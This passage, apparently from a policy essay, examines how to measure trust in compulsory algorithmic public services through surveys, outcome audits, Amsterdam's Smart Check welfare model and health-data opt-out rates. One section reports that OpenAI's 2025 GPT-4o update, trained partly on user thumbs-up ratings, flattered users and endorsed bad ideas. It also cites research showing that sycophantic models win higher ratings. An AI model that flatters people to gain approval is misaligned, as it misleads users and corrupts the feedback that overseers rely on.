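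The survey measured how common resignation is, but not how much it changes satisfaction scores. The effect could go in either direction. A resigned claimant might give every question a middling answer because she sees no point in thinking about it. She might also report being satisfied because she expects so little. For example, if she expects the portal to lose her documents, she might be satisfied with a month in which it loses only one. An agency could look for resignation by asking paired questions, as Turow and his colleagues did. It could ask claimants whether they would want a person to check their award, and then whether they think anyone would do so if they asked.

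Using a system without complaint can also be a sign of trust. In *Trust‐Affording Action*, Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025) use "quiet trust" to mean habitual, intuitive trust that people do not normally put into words. They developed the idea from four rounds of qualitative research with Finnish citizens on a Covid-19 tracing app and the algorithmic services of Finland's social insurance institution. In their account, trust becomes active and deliberate when people become uncertain, and quiet again once they settle into a routine.

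A survey question may itself cause that uncertainty. Rannisto and Vainionpää cite a 2023 government survey in which only 15 percent of Finns said they trusted AI services, a share that rose to 19 percent in 2024, although Finns' trust in public institutions is well above the OECD average. Some who answered "no" may well use such services every month without thinking about it. Their answers reflect what they think when asked about AI, which may differ from the attitude that guides them when they file a claim.

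Quiet trust and resignation therefore look identical in usage figures, and a single question about trust may not distinguish them. Quiet trust may also be unwarranted, because a habit of relying on a system can easily outlast the quality that first justified it.

### Fear of the body that asks

A claimant who has rationalised her situation believes the high rating she gives, but one who is afraid of the agency may give the same rating without believing it. Insincere answers are an obvious risk when the organisation that runs the survey also decides who gets the benefit or the job. Fear can affect a claimant's answer even if the agency would never punish anyone.

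Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their views. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues showed one group of Russians a list of political figures and asked how many they supported, but not which ones. A second group saw the same list with Vladimir Putin added. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who supported Putin, without anyone having to say whether they did. In early 2015 the estimate was about 80 percent, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions. That gap may exaggerate the concealment, because the researchers found signs that people undercount slightly when a list is longer.

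Fear had therefore inflated approval only modestly, even though people in that country had reason to be careful. The effect may differ in a benefit survey. A housing agency is much less threatening than an authoritarian state, but it knows the claimant's name and controls her rent money.

An agency could run its own list experiment by asking one group of claimants how many of three harmless statements are true of them, and asking a second group the same question with "I think the agency has underpaid me" added to the list. If the averages were 1.6 and 1.9, the agency would estimate that about 30 percent of claimants think it has underpaid them. Hiding individual answers in this way makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 if the same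 1,000 people were asked directly.

Other claimants keep quiet because an error benefits them. A woman whom the system overpays by £20 a week may have noticed the error, but she would lose money by reporting it. Surveys are therefore likely to miss errors in the claimant's favour, even where nobody fears punishment.

### Systems that learn to please

Developers can also distort users' ratings by training a system to win approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

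OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). Developers train such a model partly with reward signals, scores that push it towards some kinds of answer and away from others. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that this signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, a small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage of its checks, and it released the update because of the users' response.

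This is a problem for the method of comparing versions, because when OpenAI compared versions, users preferred the new one even though it was worse. Subtracting one rating from the other does not remove the effect of flattery, since the versions differ in how much they flatter.

Later research suggests that the problem extends beyond one update. Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, in which people discussed personal conflicts with a model. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality and trusted the model more.

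ChatGPT's users were free to leave, so dependence did not cause this distortion, but a mandate could make it last longer. A person who follows flattering advice and regrets it can normally switch to another product, and the developer may then notice the loss. An engineer whose company requires her to use one assistant can't switch, so the developer has only her ratings. This matters less for a benefit calculator that produces only a figure than for an agency's chat assistant, which has many more opportunities to flatter people.

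### Why a fixed discount does not work

A fixed correction, such as subtracting half a point from every score given by people who could not opt out, would work only if the biases were similar in size and direction everywhere.

Suppose two agencies' portals each get an average rating of 5.2. The first agency has made its portal permanently compulsory and surveys claimants under its own letterhead. Rationalisation and fear add 0.8 points, so the same claimants would have given 4.4 if they had been free to leave and to speak. At the second agency, a court may soon overturn the mandate, and an outside firm runs the survey. Reactance takes away 0.5 points, so those claimants would otherwise have given 5.7. Subtracting half a point from both ratings as a correction gives 4.7 for each, so the portals still look equally good. The first rating is then 0.3 points too high, and the second is 1 point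 too low, which is twice its original error.

The biases can also differ among claimants at the same agency. Among the frequent drivers in the speed-limit experiment, the effects of a certain and an uncertain restriction were almost exactly equal and opposite. If half of an agency's claimants thought the portal was permanent and half expected a court to restore paper claims, the errors might cancel out in the average, and the overall score would be right by luck. Comparisons between groups of claimants could still be badly wrong if, for example, younger claimants were more likely to have heard about the court case.

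### What anonymous surveys can fix

Defenders of user surveys reply that claimants would have much less to fear if an independent body ran the survey, collected no names and gave the agency only totals. This is a good answer to fear of reprisal, provided that people believe the promise of anonymity. But an engineer in a team of six may reasonably suspect that her job title and writing style will identify her even without her name.

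Anonymity does much less to correct distortion from rationalisation and reactance, because people sincerely hold the opinions they report. Participants in the speed-limit study answered online, to researchers who had no power over their driving, and their attitudes still shifted in both directions. Shepherd and Kay's participants also had no obvious reason to fear the psychologists who asked how much they trusted the government.

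Anonymity also does little for a resigned claimant, who stays silent because she expects nothing to change. Independence could help her if the body that runs the survey can also make the agency respond, and if she has seen it do so. Neither anonymity nor independence helps when a system has learned to please its users, because people who like a flattering answer will say so to anyone.

Anonymity also makes it harder to compare versions, because an evaluator cannot match each person's answers from before and after a change and would have to compare averages instead. An outside body could make matching possible by holding a code for each person and keeping it from the agency, but frightened claimants would then have to trust that body too.

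Questions about facts, such as whether a payment was late, can also help detect distortion, because an independent body could check claimants' answers against payment records. If the claimants who depended most on the benefit reported late payments as accurately as other claimants but rated the service more highly, dependence would probably be affecting their opinion of it but not their account of what happened.

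## The view that oversight should measure the system itself

An evaluator who can check claimants' answers against payment records could also use the records to check the payments, without asking claimants anything. Some philosophers and legal scholars think that oversight should start with checks of the system itself. They argue that people who depend on a system need to know whether it works as it should, and that they cannot learn this from a measure of how much others trust it.

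### Well-placed trust

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that how much people trust something doesn't show how trustworthy it is. She compares this inference to an advertiser's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong, and replies that they can be. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she concludes that more trust is a poor aim, and that people should try to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in a particular matter.

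O'Neill thinks researchers study trust so much because it is easy to measure. Trustworthiness is harder to measure, since anyone untrustworthy has to hide the fact. She also separates attitudes from judgements. People can hold a general attitude towards bankers or housing agencies whatever the evidence, but evidence can prove their judgement of a particular agency wrong. Polls mostly collect attitudes. O'Neill notes elsewhere that these are useful to people who want to influence the public, but they offer little help to anyone deciding whom to trust.

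Defenders of user surveys could accept most of this, because it counts mainly against general questions about trust and not against factual ones.

O'Neill's argument also assumes that people can act on what they learn by withholding trust. The housing claimant can refuse to trust the portal, but she still has to use it. Evidence that the portal makes mistakes could prompt her to check her award. Otherwise, the evidence helps her mainly if someone with power over the agency acts on it, such as a court, an ombudsman or an elected council.

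### Whose acceptable risk

Regulators may replace trustworthiness with something easier to certify. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue that the European Commission confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk in its 2021 proposal for the Act. The proposal required an assessment of each high-risk system before it went on the market, and any remaining risks had to be "acceptable".

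Acceptability depends on who is judging, and the proposal left most of these judgements to developers, who have an interest in selling the system. It defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for decision subjects. Suppose a developer finds that its benefit calculator underpays 2 percent of claimants by £15 a week. The developer may consider this acceptable because clerks used to make more mistakes, but the underpaid claimants have not agreed to it. The error rate does not depend on either party's opinion.

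Laux and colleagues also argue that institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through repeated controls, communication and accountability, so labelling a product before it goes on sale is not enough. Their criticism concerns the proposed AI Act, but it probably still applies in part to the adopted version. A later article, *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, describes how the adopted Act uses risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness", such as the CE mark on high-risk systems.

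### Popularity and legitimacy

Citizens often cannot avoid a public service that uses AI. Laux and colleagues point out that this raises a question of legitimacy, because public authorities have to justify coercive power. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, explain why public approval does not answer that question. They consider power legitimate if it meets the moral conditions for some people to hold power over others. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that those conditions are met, but the public can be wrong, as it was about Enron and Volkswagen before their misconduct came out.

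Stone and Mittelstadt expect this kind of mistake to be especially common with automated decisions. People become reluctant to re-evaluate an institution once it is part of their daily lives, and they tend to assume computers are objective. Companies also keep many of these systems secret.

Even an accurate measure of approval would not show that every claimant consents. If 90 percent of claimants like the portal, the other 10 percent are still subject to it, and the majority cannot consent for them. Consent also requires information and a reasonable alternative, and the housing claimant has neither. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power. On that view, a vote by elected representatives could do more to make an unpopular portal legitimate than any satisfaction score.

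They don't think every automated system needs a new vote. An agency that already has lawful power to set awards can keep using it. But if a software contractor decides how the calculator treats irregular wages, the contractor has gained power over claimants that nobody gave it.

### How an outcome audit works

An outcome audit starts with the contract, which is what people trust the system to do. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, divides a contract into the cases it covers, the tasks used to measure the system, and a rule for what counts as success. If evaluators have enough independent samples of those cases, they can estimate directly whether the system meets the contract. Shen argues that they do not need to understand the model's inner workings.

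For the housing portal, the contract might cover every claim decided in a year, including refusals. The task would be to pay what the law prescribes, and the rule might allow errors of more than £1 a week in at most 2 percent of cases. The agency should publish these terms before anyone sees the results, since otherwise it could choose a rule it knows the results satisfy.

The auditor then draws cases at random from the complete list of decisions, including those that nobody appealed. She should draw them after the agency has made the decisions, so that staff cannot take extra care over the cases she will check. Reviewers from outside the agency work out each award from the original documents. They should not see the system's answer first, because it may influence theirs. When a reviewer and the system disagree, a second reviewer looks at the case.

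Finally, the auditor reports the errors by type and by group. Types matter because an agency whose underpayments and overpayments cancel out could spend the right total while paying thousands of people the wrong amount. A wrongful refusal also does far more harm than an overpayment of £2, so a single error rate can hide the most serious failures.

This method largely passes the test for a good indicator, because making the portal compulsory does not change what claimants are legally entitled to. A mandate can still affect the error rate by changing who uses the portal. If people with complicated claims used to apply on paper, the rate may rise when they have to apply online, even though the software is the same. The auditor can check for this by comparing similar claims from before and after the mandate.

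### What a sample can show

Suppose the reviewers find 18 errors in 600 cases, a rate of 3 percent. For a random sample of n cases with an observed error rate p, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 600, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 1.6 and 4.4 percent, so the agency could not say with confidence whether it had met a limit of 2 percent. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many cases.

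An auditor who finds no errors in a sample of 300 decisions has not proved that the system makes none. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore rule out rates much above 1 percent, but not a rate just below it. In a system that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a rate just below 1 percent would mean nearly 1,000 wrong decisions.

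Small groups need larger samples than their share of the population would suggest. If one claimant in ten has irregular hours, a random sample of 600 will contain only about 60 of them, and an error rate of 10 percent in that group would have a margin of error of nearly 8 points. The auditor could instead sample 300 claimants with irregular hours and 300 with steady ones. If she found 18 errors in the first group and 6 in the second, the rates would be 6 and 2 percent. The 4-point difference would have a margin of about 3.1 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. To get the overall rate, she would have to weight the groups by their real size, which gives 2.4 percent rather than the 4 percent she would get by counting 24 errors in 600 cases.

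These margins account only for chance in which cases were sampled, but reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2 percent of correct decisions, a system with 6 real errors in 600 cases will appear to have about 18. A second review of disputed cases corrects many of these wrong rejections. It misses cases where the first reviewer and the system made the same mistake, so the auditor should also recheck some of the cases on which they agreed.

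A claimant's trust becomes warranted only if the audit's findings can affect it. O'Neill says that systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to perform well and give the public evidence it can use, and that many fail to provide such evidence. A 200-page audit report would be of little use to most claimants. A sentence in the award letter could help more, such as "We checked 600 awards this spring and 18 were wrong, 15 of them too low."

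### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare system in much this way and then abandoned it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Caseworkers normally decided which applications to send to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators but find a larger share of applications with real problems.

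Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that gave each welfare application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The model used 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, age or nationality. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, had obtained the code and documents through a public records request. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy", though caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

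The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 in what it called a pre-pilot. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, with no consequences for the applicants. The city mainly measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports also calculated other measures from the city's figures for the original model.

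| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, improving a model on one measure generally makes it worse on another. An auditor therefore has to choose a definition of fairness before reporting whether a system is fair, and that choice belongs in the contract.

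The city checked its caseworkers too, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It then tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data, for example by giving less weight to problem cases involving people with non-Western nationalities and more to those involving people with Western nationalities. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. In internal tests it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story Lighthouse produced with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

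In mid-2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

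Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data where problem cases were far more common than in real life. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be 12.2 percent. That gap of 2.2 points would be smaller than its margin of error, about 3.1 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 25 percent of the men, the gap would be 5.5 points with a margin of 4.4, and chance would be a poor explanation.

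The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, but according to the Pulitzer Center story, a person also reviewed each application. If the model replaced their screening, the city could compare its results only with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, which is a weaker test.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

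The Smart Check case supports measuring the system directly. A woman who was wrongly flagged would have known that she was being investigated, but not that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men, so a survey of applicants could hardly have revealed the pattern.

It also shows that a single audit can guarantee little. The pre-pilot gave the city good reason to think its model was fair and accurate, but the pilot contradicted this within months. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff, alongside a note that it is no longer in use. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If so, audits have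 to continue for as long as a system is in use.

An audit can also miss bias against groups that nobody thought to check. The city did not test whether the model treated parents differently. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents and that correcting its nationality bias had widened the gap for full-time parents.

Defenders of consultation can point to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 it told the city to stop the experiment, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said the risk of discrimination was one reason the council objected. The council had no error rates and could not have told the city which groups the model would wrongly flag. But it identified the danger at almost no cost, more than a year before the pilot revealed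 it.

### When there is no agreed answer

An auditor can calculate a housing award from the law, but whether an application is "worth investigating" is partly a matter of opinion. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to interpretation. In such cases, the system is not necessarily wrong when a reviewer disagrees with it.

One remedy is to have two reviewers decide each case separately. If they disagree with each other in 15 percent of cases and with the system in 16 percent, the system differs from a reviewer about as often as another reviewer would. This is useful, but reviewers who share a prejudice will agree with each other and with a model trained on their decisions.

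Another approach is to examine how stable a system's advice is. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a four-stage procedure for doing this with language models that choose between two options. It defines epistemic warrant as how widely a recommendation is supported across different versions of a decision. This is a property of the recommendation, whereas warranted trust concerns a person's attitude.

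- Ask the model the same question repeatedly.
- Ask it in other words, or with the options in reverse order.
- Ask about narrower cases, such as HR managers when the question concerned managers.
- Ask about broader or related cases, such as all employees.

A recommendation has no warrant if it changes in either of the first two stages, conditional warrant if it first changes in the third, basic warrant if it first changes in the fourth, and strong warrant if it never changes.

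Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 questions that had no readily verifiable answer. The weakest model had no warrant for 81 of its recommendations, and the best had none for 25. People tended to agree more with each other on questions where a model's recommendation had stronger warrant, with statistically significant correlations of between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models. The models' confidence was a poor substitute for measuring warrant. Two models were 100 percent confident about whether a musician should sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but their answers failed the first two stages.

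In a separate test, experts sorted 40 questions into the four categories in advance. The procedure matched the experts' category for between 30 and 60 percent of the questions, depending on the model, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

Suppose a housing officer asks a chat assistant which of two families should get the only emergency flat. She has little reason to rely on the answer if it changes when she names the families in the other order. An answer that never changes shows only that the assistant is consistent, and an assistant that always favoured smaller families could pass every stage of Vardi and Sedoc's method. They acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could get strong warrant for everything, and that testing too few variations can only make warrant look stronger than it is. Their method is therefore better at identifying advice that needs more scrutiny than at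 showing that advice is right.

### Auditors who depend on the agency

An auditor usually needs the agency's data, and often its money. Amsterdam was unusually cooperative, but Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on how the model had scored real applicants. So the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them and sent back the totals.

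The city could have invented the numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier analysis, including the way it had split its data into training and testing sets. Some figures for the corrected model also differed from those the city had published, by more than rounding could explain. So even an honest agency may be unable to give an auditor reliable figures.

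Dependence on the agency is a reason to change who controls the audit. A public body with legal access to the records could draw the sample, hire the reviewers, and publish the results without the agency's approval. Some incentives to cheat would remain. O'Neill warns that people who have to meet a target often neglect the work the target was supposed to measure. An agency might improve its audited error rate by discouraging people with complicated claims from applying, so the auditor would also need to count abandoned claims.

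O'Neill also suggests a kind of evidence that does not depend on an auditor's access. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it will take them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. A housing agency could similarly promise to pay £200 to anyone it underpays. The promise would be expensive for an agency that made many mistakes, so making it would be some evidence that the agency makes few. Claimants would still have to find out that they had been underpaid, which is much harder than noticing that socks are the wrong colour.

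### Correct decisions under an unjust rule

An audit compares decisions with a rule, so it can find every decision correct even when the rule is unjust. If a law cuts housing benefit for anyone who misses one appointment, whatever the reason, a perfectly accurate system will cut the benefit of someone who missed hers because she was in hospital.

Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from questions about how that person uses it and for what purpose. Someone might manage a friend's money better than the friend does, but this would not entitle her to take over his bank account. Accuracy and fairness concern how an agency uses its power, so showing that Smart Check makes few mistakes does not show that Amsterdam was entitled to use it. City council members learned about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the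 city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

Supporters of audits can accept all this and still insist on measuring errors, since claimants under an unjust rule are worse off if the agency also applies it wrongly. They can also audit more than one contract. In the housing case, reviewers could record whether each award matched the legal amount and whether it covered the rent on a modest local flat. If 97 percent of awards were legally correct but only 40 percent covered the rent, the software would be working well, but elected representatives would have evidence that the law set awards too low.

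## The view that people need a real choice first

An audit can show that the housing portal pays claimants the right amount, but not whether they would still use it if they could apply another way. Some argue that the agency should give them that choice before it tries to measure trust. They reason that usage stopped being evidence of trust when claimants had too much to lose by refusing, so it should become evidence again once they can refuse without losing much.

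European data protection law treats consent in a similar way. In *The European Union general data protection regulation*, Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) explain that the regulation (GDPR) reflects scepticism about "take it or leave it" consent. If that kind of consent could justify any use of data, the law would only make people click "I agree" more often. The claimant who files through the only available portal has agreed to it in much the same sense.

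A hiring experiment in the Philippines gives some idea of how much it matters what people lose by refusing AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

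About 5 percent of the interviews in the AI condition ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI. These applicants could not take the test that the firm required before making an offer. When applicants could ask for a human without ending their application, 22 percent of those who made a choice did so. An evaluator who counted only the applicants who refused the AI interview would therefore have missed roughly three quarters of those who preferred a human.

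### An opt-out open to everyone

The simplest way to create a choice is to let everyone opt out and count how many do. A claimant will normally opt out only if she knows that she can and thinks it is worth the trouble, so

opt-out rate = share who know they can refuse × share of those who think it worth the trouble

A rate of 3 percent could mean that nearly everyone accepts the system, that few people know about the alternative, or that the form is hard to find.

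Two national health data schemes show how much the opt-out rate can vary. People could refuse either one and still see their doctor, though neither was an AI system. Australia's My Health Record lets healthcare providers share a patient's records online, and the government created a record for everyone who did not opt out by 31 January 2019. In England, patients can stop the National Health Service (NHS) from using their confidential data for research and planning. Many opted out in 2021, after the government announced a central database of GP records.

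| Scheme | Opted out | People covered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Health Record, 2016 trials | 22,420 | about 1.2 million | 1.9% |
| My Health Record, January 2019 | 2,517,921 | 25,459,544 | 9.9% |
| England, end of May 2021 | 1,683,420 | 60,798,847 | 2.8% |
| England, end of June 2021 | 3,023,282 | 60,860,759 | 5.0% |

The Australian figures come from an official answer to the Parliament of Australia and from iTnews' *Millions opt-out of My Health Record*. The English figures come from Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), *NHS national data opt-outs*.

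An opt-out rate can be used to support almost any conclusion if nobody says beforehand what rate would be bad. Australian officials described the 1.9 percent opt-out rate in the trials as in line with international experience. The national rate was five times higher, and a health department official told senators that it too was in line with expectations, because the minister had wanted 90 percent participation (The New Daily, 2019).

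Awareness explains part of the difference. By September 2018, about 3 percent of eligible Australians had opted out of My Health Record, but a Senate inquiry heard that four in ten people did not know they would get a record (McDonald, 2018, *Opt-out rate for My Health Record just over three per cent*). Assuming only people who knew about the scheme could opt out, the rate among them was about 5 percent.

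The deadline also affected the opt-out rate. The government extended it by three months after people raised privacy concerns and reported trouble opting out. About 1.4 million people opted out during the extension, according to SBS's *My Health opt-outs jump to 2.5 million*. Without the extension, the final opt-out rate would have been about 4.4 percent. In a response to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2020) gave the "consumer participation rate" as 90.1 percent, which counts people who had never heard of the scheme as participants.

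Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* reports that 107,249 people in England opted out in May 2021 and nearly twelve times as many in June, after the mainstream media took up the story. The approaching deadline probably contributed to the increase. An evaluator comparing the two months could not tell how many people objected to the new database and how many had only just learned they could refuse older uses of their data.

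Someone else may also have made a person's choice for them. *National data opt out programme*, a study of maternity statistics, reports that in 2018 every patient at some GP practices had opted out, which makes it doubtful that they all decided for themselves.

Opt-outs can also distort other measurements. Tazare and colleagues explain that researchers lose the records of people who opt out, and may find false patterns if those people differ from everyone else. An audit of the housing portal would have the same problem if the claimants whose awards the portal got wrong were the ones who left. The auditor should therefore count opt-outs as well as abandoned claims.

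### Opting out of AI in the NHS

Two recent NHS cases show further limits of opt-out rates. In September 2026 James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs that mistrust of the American data company Palantir was driving patients to opt out of data sharing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, puts the increase at roughly 60,000 people in four months, or about 0.1 percent of the people registered with a GP in 2021.

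Patients may have good reasons to distrust a supplier without knowing how well its software works. The opt-out also covers many uses of data at once, so a patient who objects to one company has to withdraw from unrelated medical research.

The other case is Foresight, a generative AI model for predicting patients' health. Researchers trained it on NHS data from 57 million people, after removing details such as names. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the NHS had collected the GP data for Covid-19 research, and that NHS England paused the project in 2025 after a committee of GPs said nobody had told them about this use. The RCGP (2025), the professional body for GPs, said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its intended scope.

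Foresight's GP data excluded patients who had refused to share their GP records, but that opt-out did not cover hospital visits or vaccination records. According to ZME Science, nobody can remove a person's record from such a model after training. The national opt-out rate therefore did not measure how many people accepted Foresight, because most had probably never heard of it and those who had could withhold only their GP records.

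### A human route for a random sample

An agency can learn more by offering a random sample of people an equally good alternative and comparing them with everyone else. Suppose the housing agency has 100,000 claimants and writes to 10,000 of them, chosen at random, offering to have a caseworker handle their claims under the same rules and as quickly as the portal would. If 1,500 accept, the agency knows that about 15 percent of its claimants would leave the portal on those terms.

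It can also find out whether leaving helps them. It should not simply compare those 1,500 people with the claimants who stayed, because people with complicated claims may be more likely to want a caseworker. It should compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not:

effect on people who switch = (average result with the offer − average result without it) / share who switch

Suppose an auditor checks 5,000 awards from each group and finds errors in 3.0 percent of awards in the group with the offer and 4.2 percent in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. If the offer affected only the people who accepted it, their error rate fell by 1.2 / 0.15, or 8 points. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but it would be good evidence that the portal serves these claimants badly.

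The random offer could also help settle the dispute over user surveys. The agency could ask both groups to rate the portal a week after the letters go out, before anyone has switched. Both groups would have used the same software, but only one could leave it. If the group that could leave gave lower ratings, the difference would be an estimate of how much dependence inflates ratings.

The hiring experiment came close to this design, but applicants could talk to the AI almost at once, while a human interview took longer to arrange. The AI agent also phoned people who had not chosen in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. About 82 percent of remote applicants who made a choice picked the AI, compared with 69 percent of those who had come to a recruitment office. Convenience may explain some of that gap, though the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

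People's choices were also a poor guide to which interviewer would serve them better. Applicants assigned to the AI received job offers 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 8.7 percent for those assigned to a human. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive. Applicants who chose a human may therefore have slightly reduced their chances of an offer, but they also had higher test scores and may have had good reason to expect that a recruiter would suit them.

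Evaluators who offer no alternative can still measure refusal by randomly varying the procedure and counting how many people drop out. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Brave New World of Hiring* with 3,296 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Asking applicants to record their answers without an interviewer reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with no interview. A live online interview reduced it by 17 points, but only 94 people were in that group. A separate experiment suggested that people saw recorded interviews as less fair and more competitive.

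Some applicants in each recorded group had their answers assessed by people, so the 45 points measure resistance to the recorded format more than to AI. The AI tool that scored the interviews predicted applicants' later careers better than professional recruiters did, so a system can be accurate even when many people refuse it. The method also wouldn't suit a benefit agency, because a claimant who drops out loses her rent money.

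### Slow, stigmatised and unknown alternatives

Both an open opt-out and a random offer will understate how many people object to a system if the alternative is worse. If a caseworker takes eight weeks and the portal takes two, a claimant who distrusts the portal may still use it because her rent is due. The agency could measure the effect of the delay by varying it at random. If 15 percent choose the caseworker when the wait is two weeks but only 4 percent do when it is eight, the lower figure is mostly due to the longer wait.

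People may also avoid an alternative because of what choosing it would reveal about them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who used the hiring data to model the effects of employers treating an applicant's choice of interviewer as information about the applicant. In the model, strong applicants gained and weaker ones did worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random, even in the version where applicants knew employers were using their choice this way.

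A housing agency might similarly suspect that people who ask for a caseworker have something to hide. Claimants who feared this would stay with the portal, and the low number of requests for a caseworker would look like trust in the portal. To prevent this, the agency would have to keep the choice out of claimants' files and out of any fraud-detection model.

An alternative doesn't help people who don't know there is anything to refuse. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, 16 percent said their healthcare providers had used AI in their care and 46 percent did not know. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, compares this with the American Medical Association's report that 81 percent of the physicians it surveyed use AI in their practices. That figure includes 9 percent who were unsure which uses applied to them, and a doctor may use AI without using it for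 every patient. Even so, many patients could not have refused a system they did not know about.

A letter with a random offer can solve this problem for recipients who read it. Before treating silence as a decision to stay, the agency could phone some recipients to check whether they understood the offer.

### What the law lets people refuse

Few people have a legal right to the kind of choice these designs require. In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused housing benefit would normally count as such an effect.

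Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that she has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with safeguards. A government can therefore pass a law that lets its benefit agency decide claims automatically, and claimants would have no right under Article 22 to use another route.

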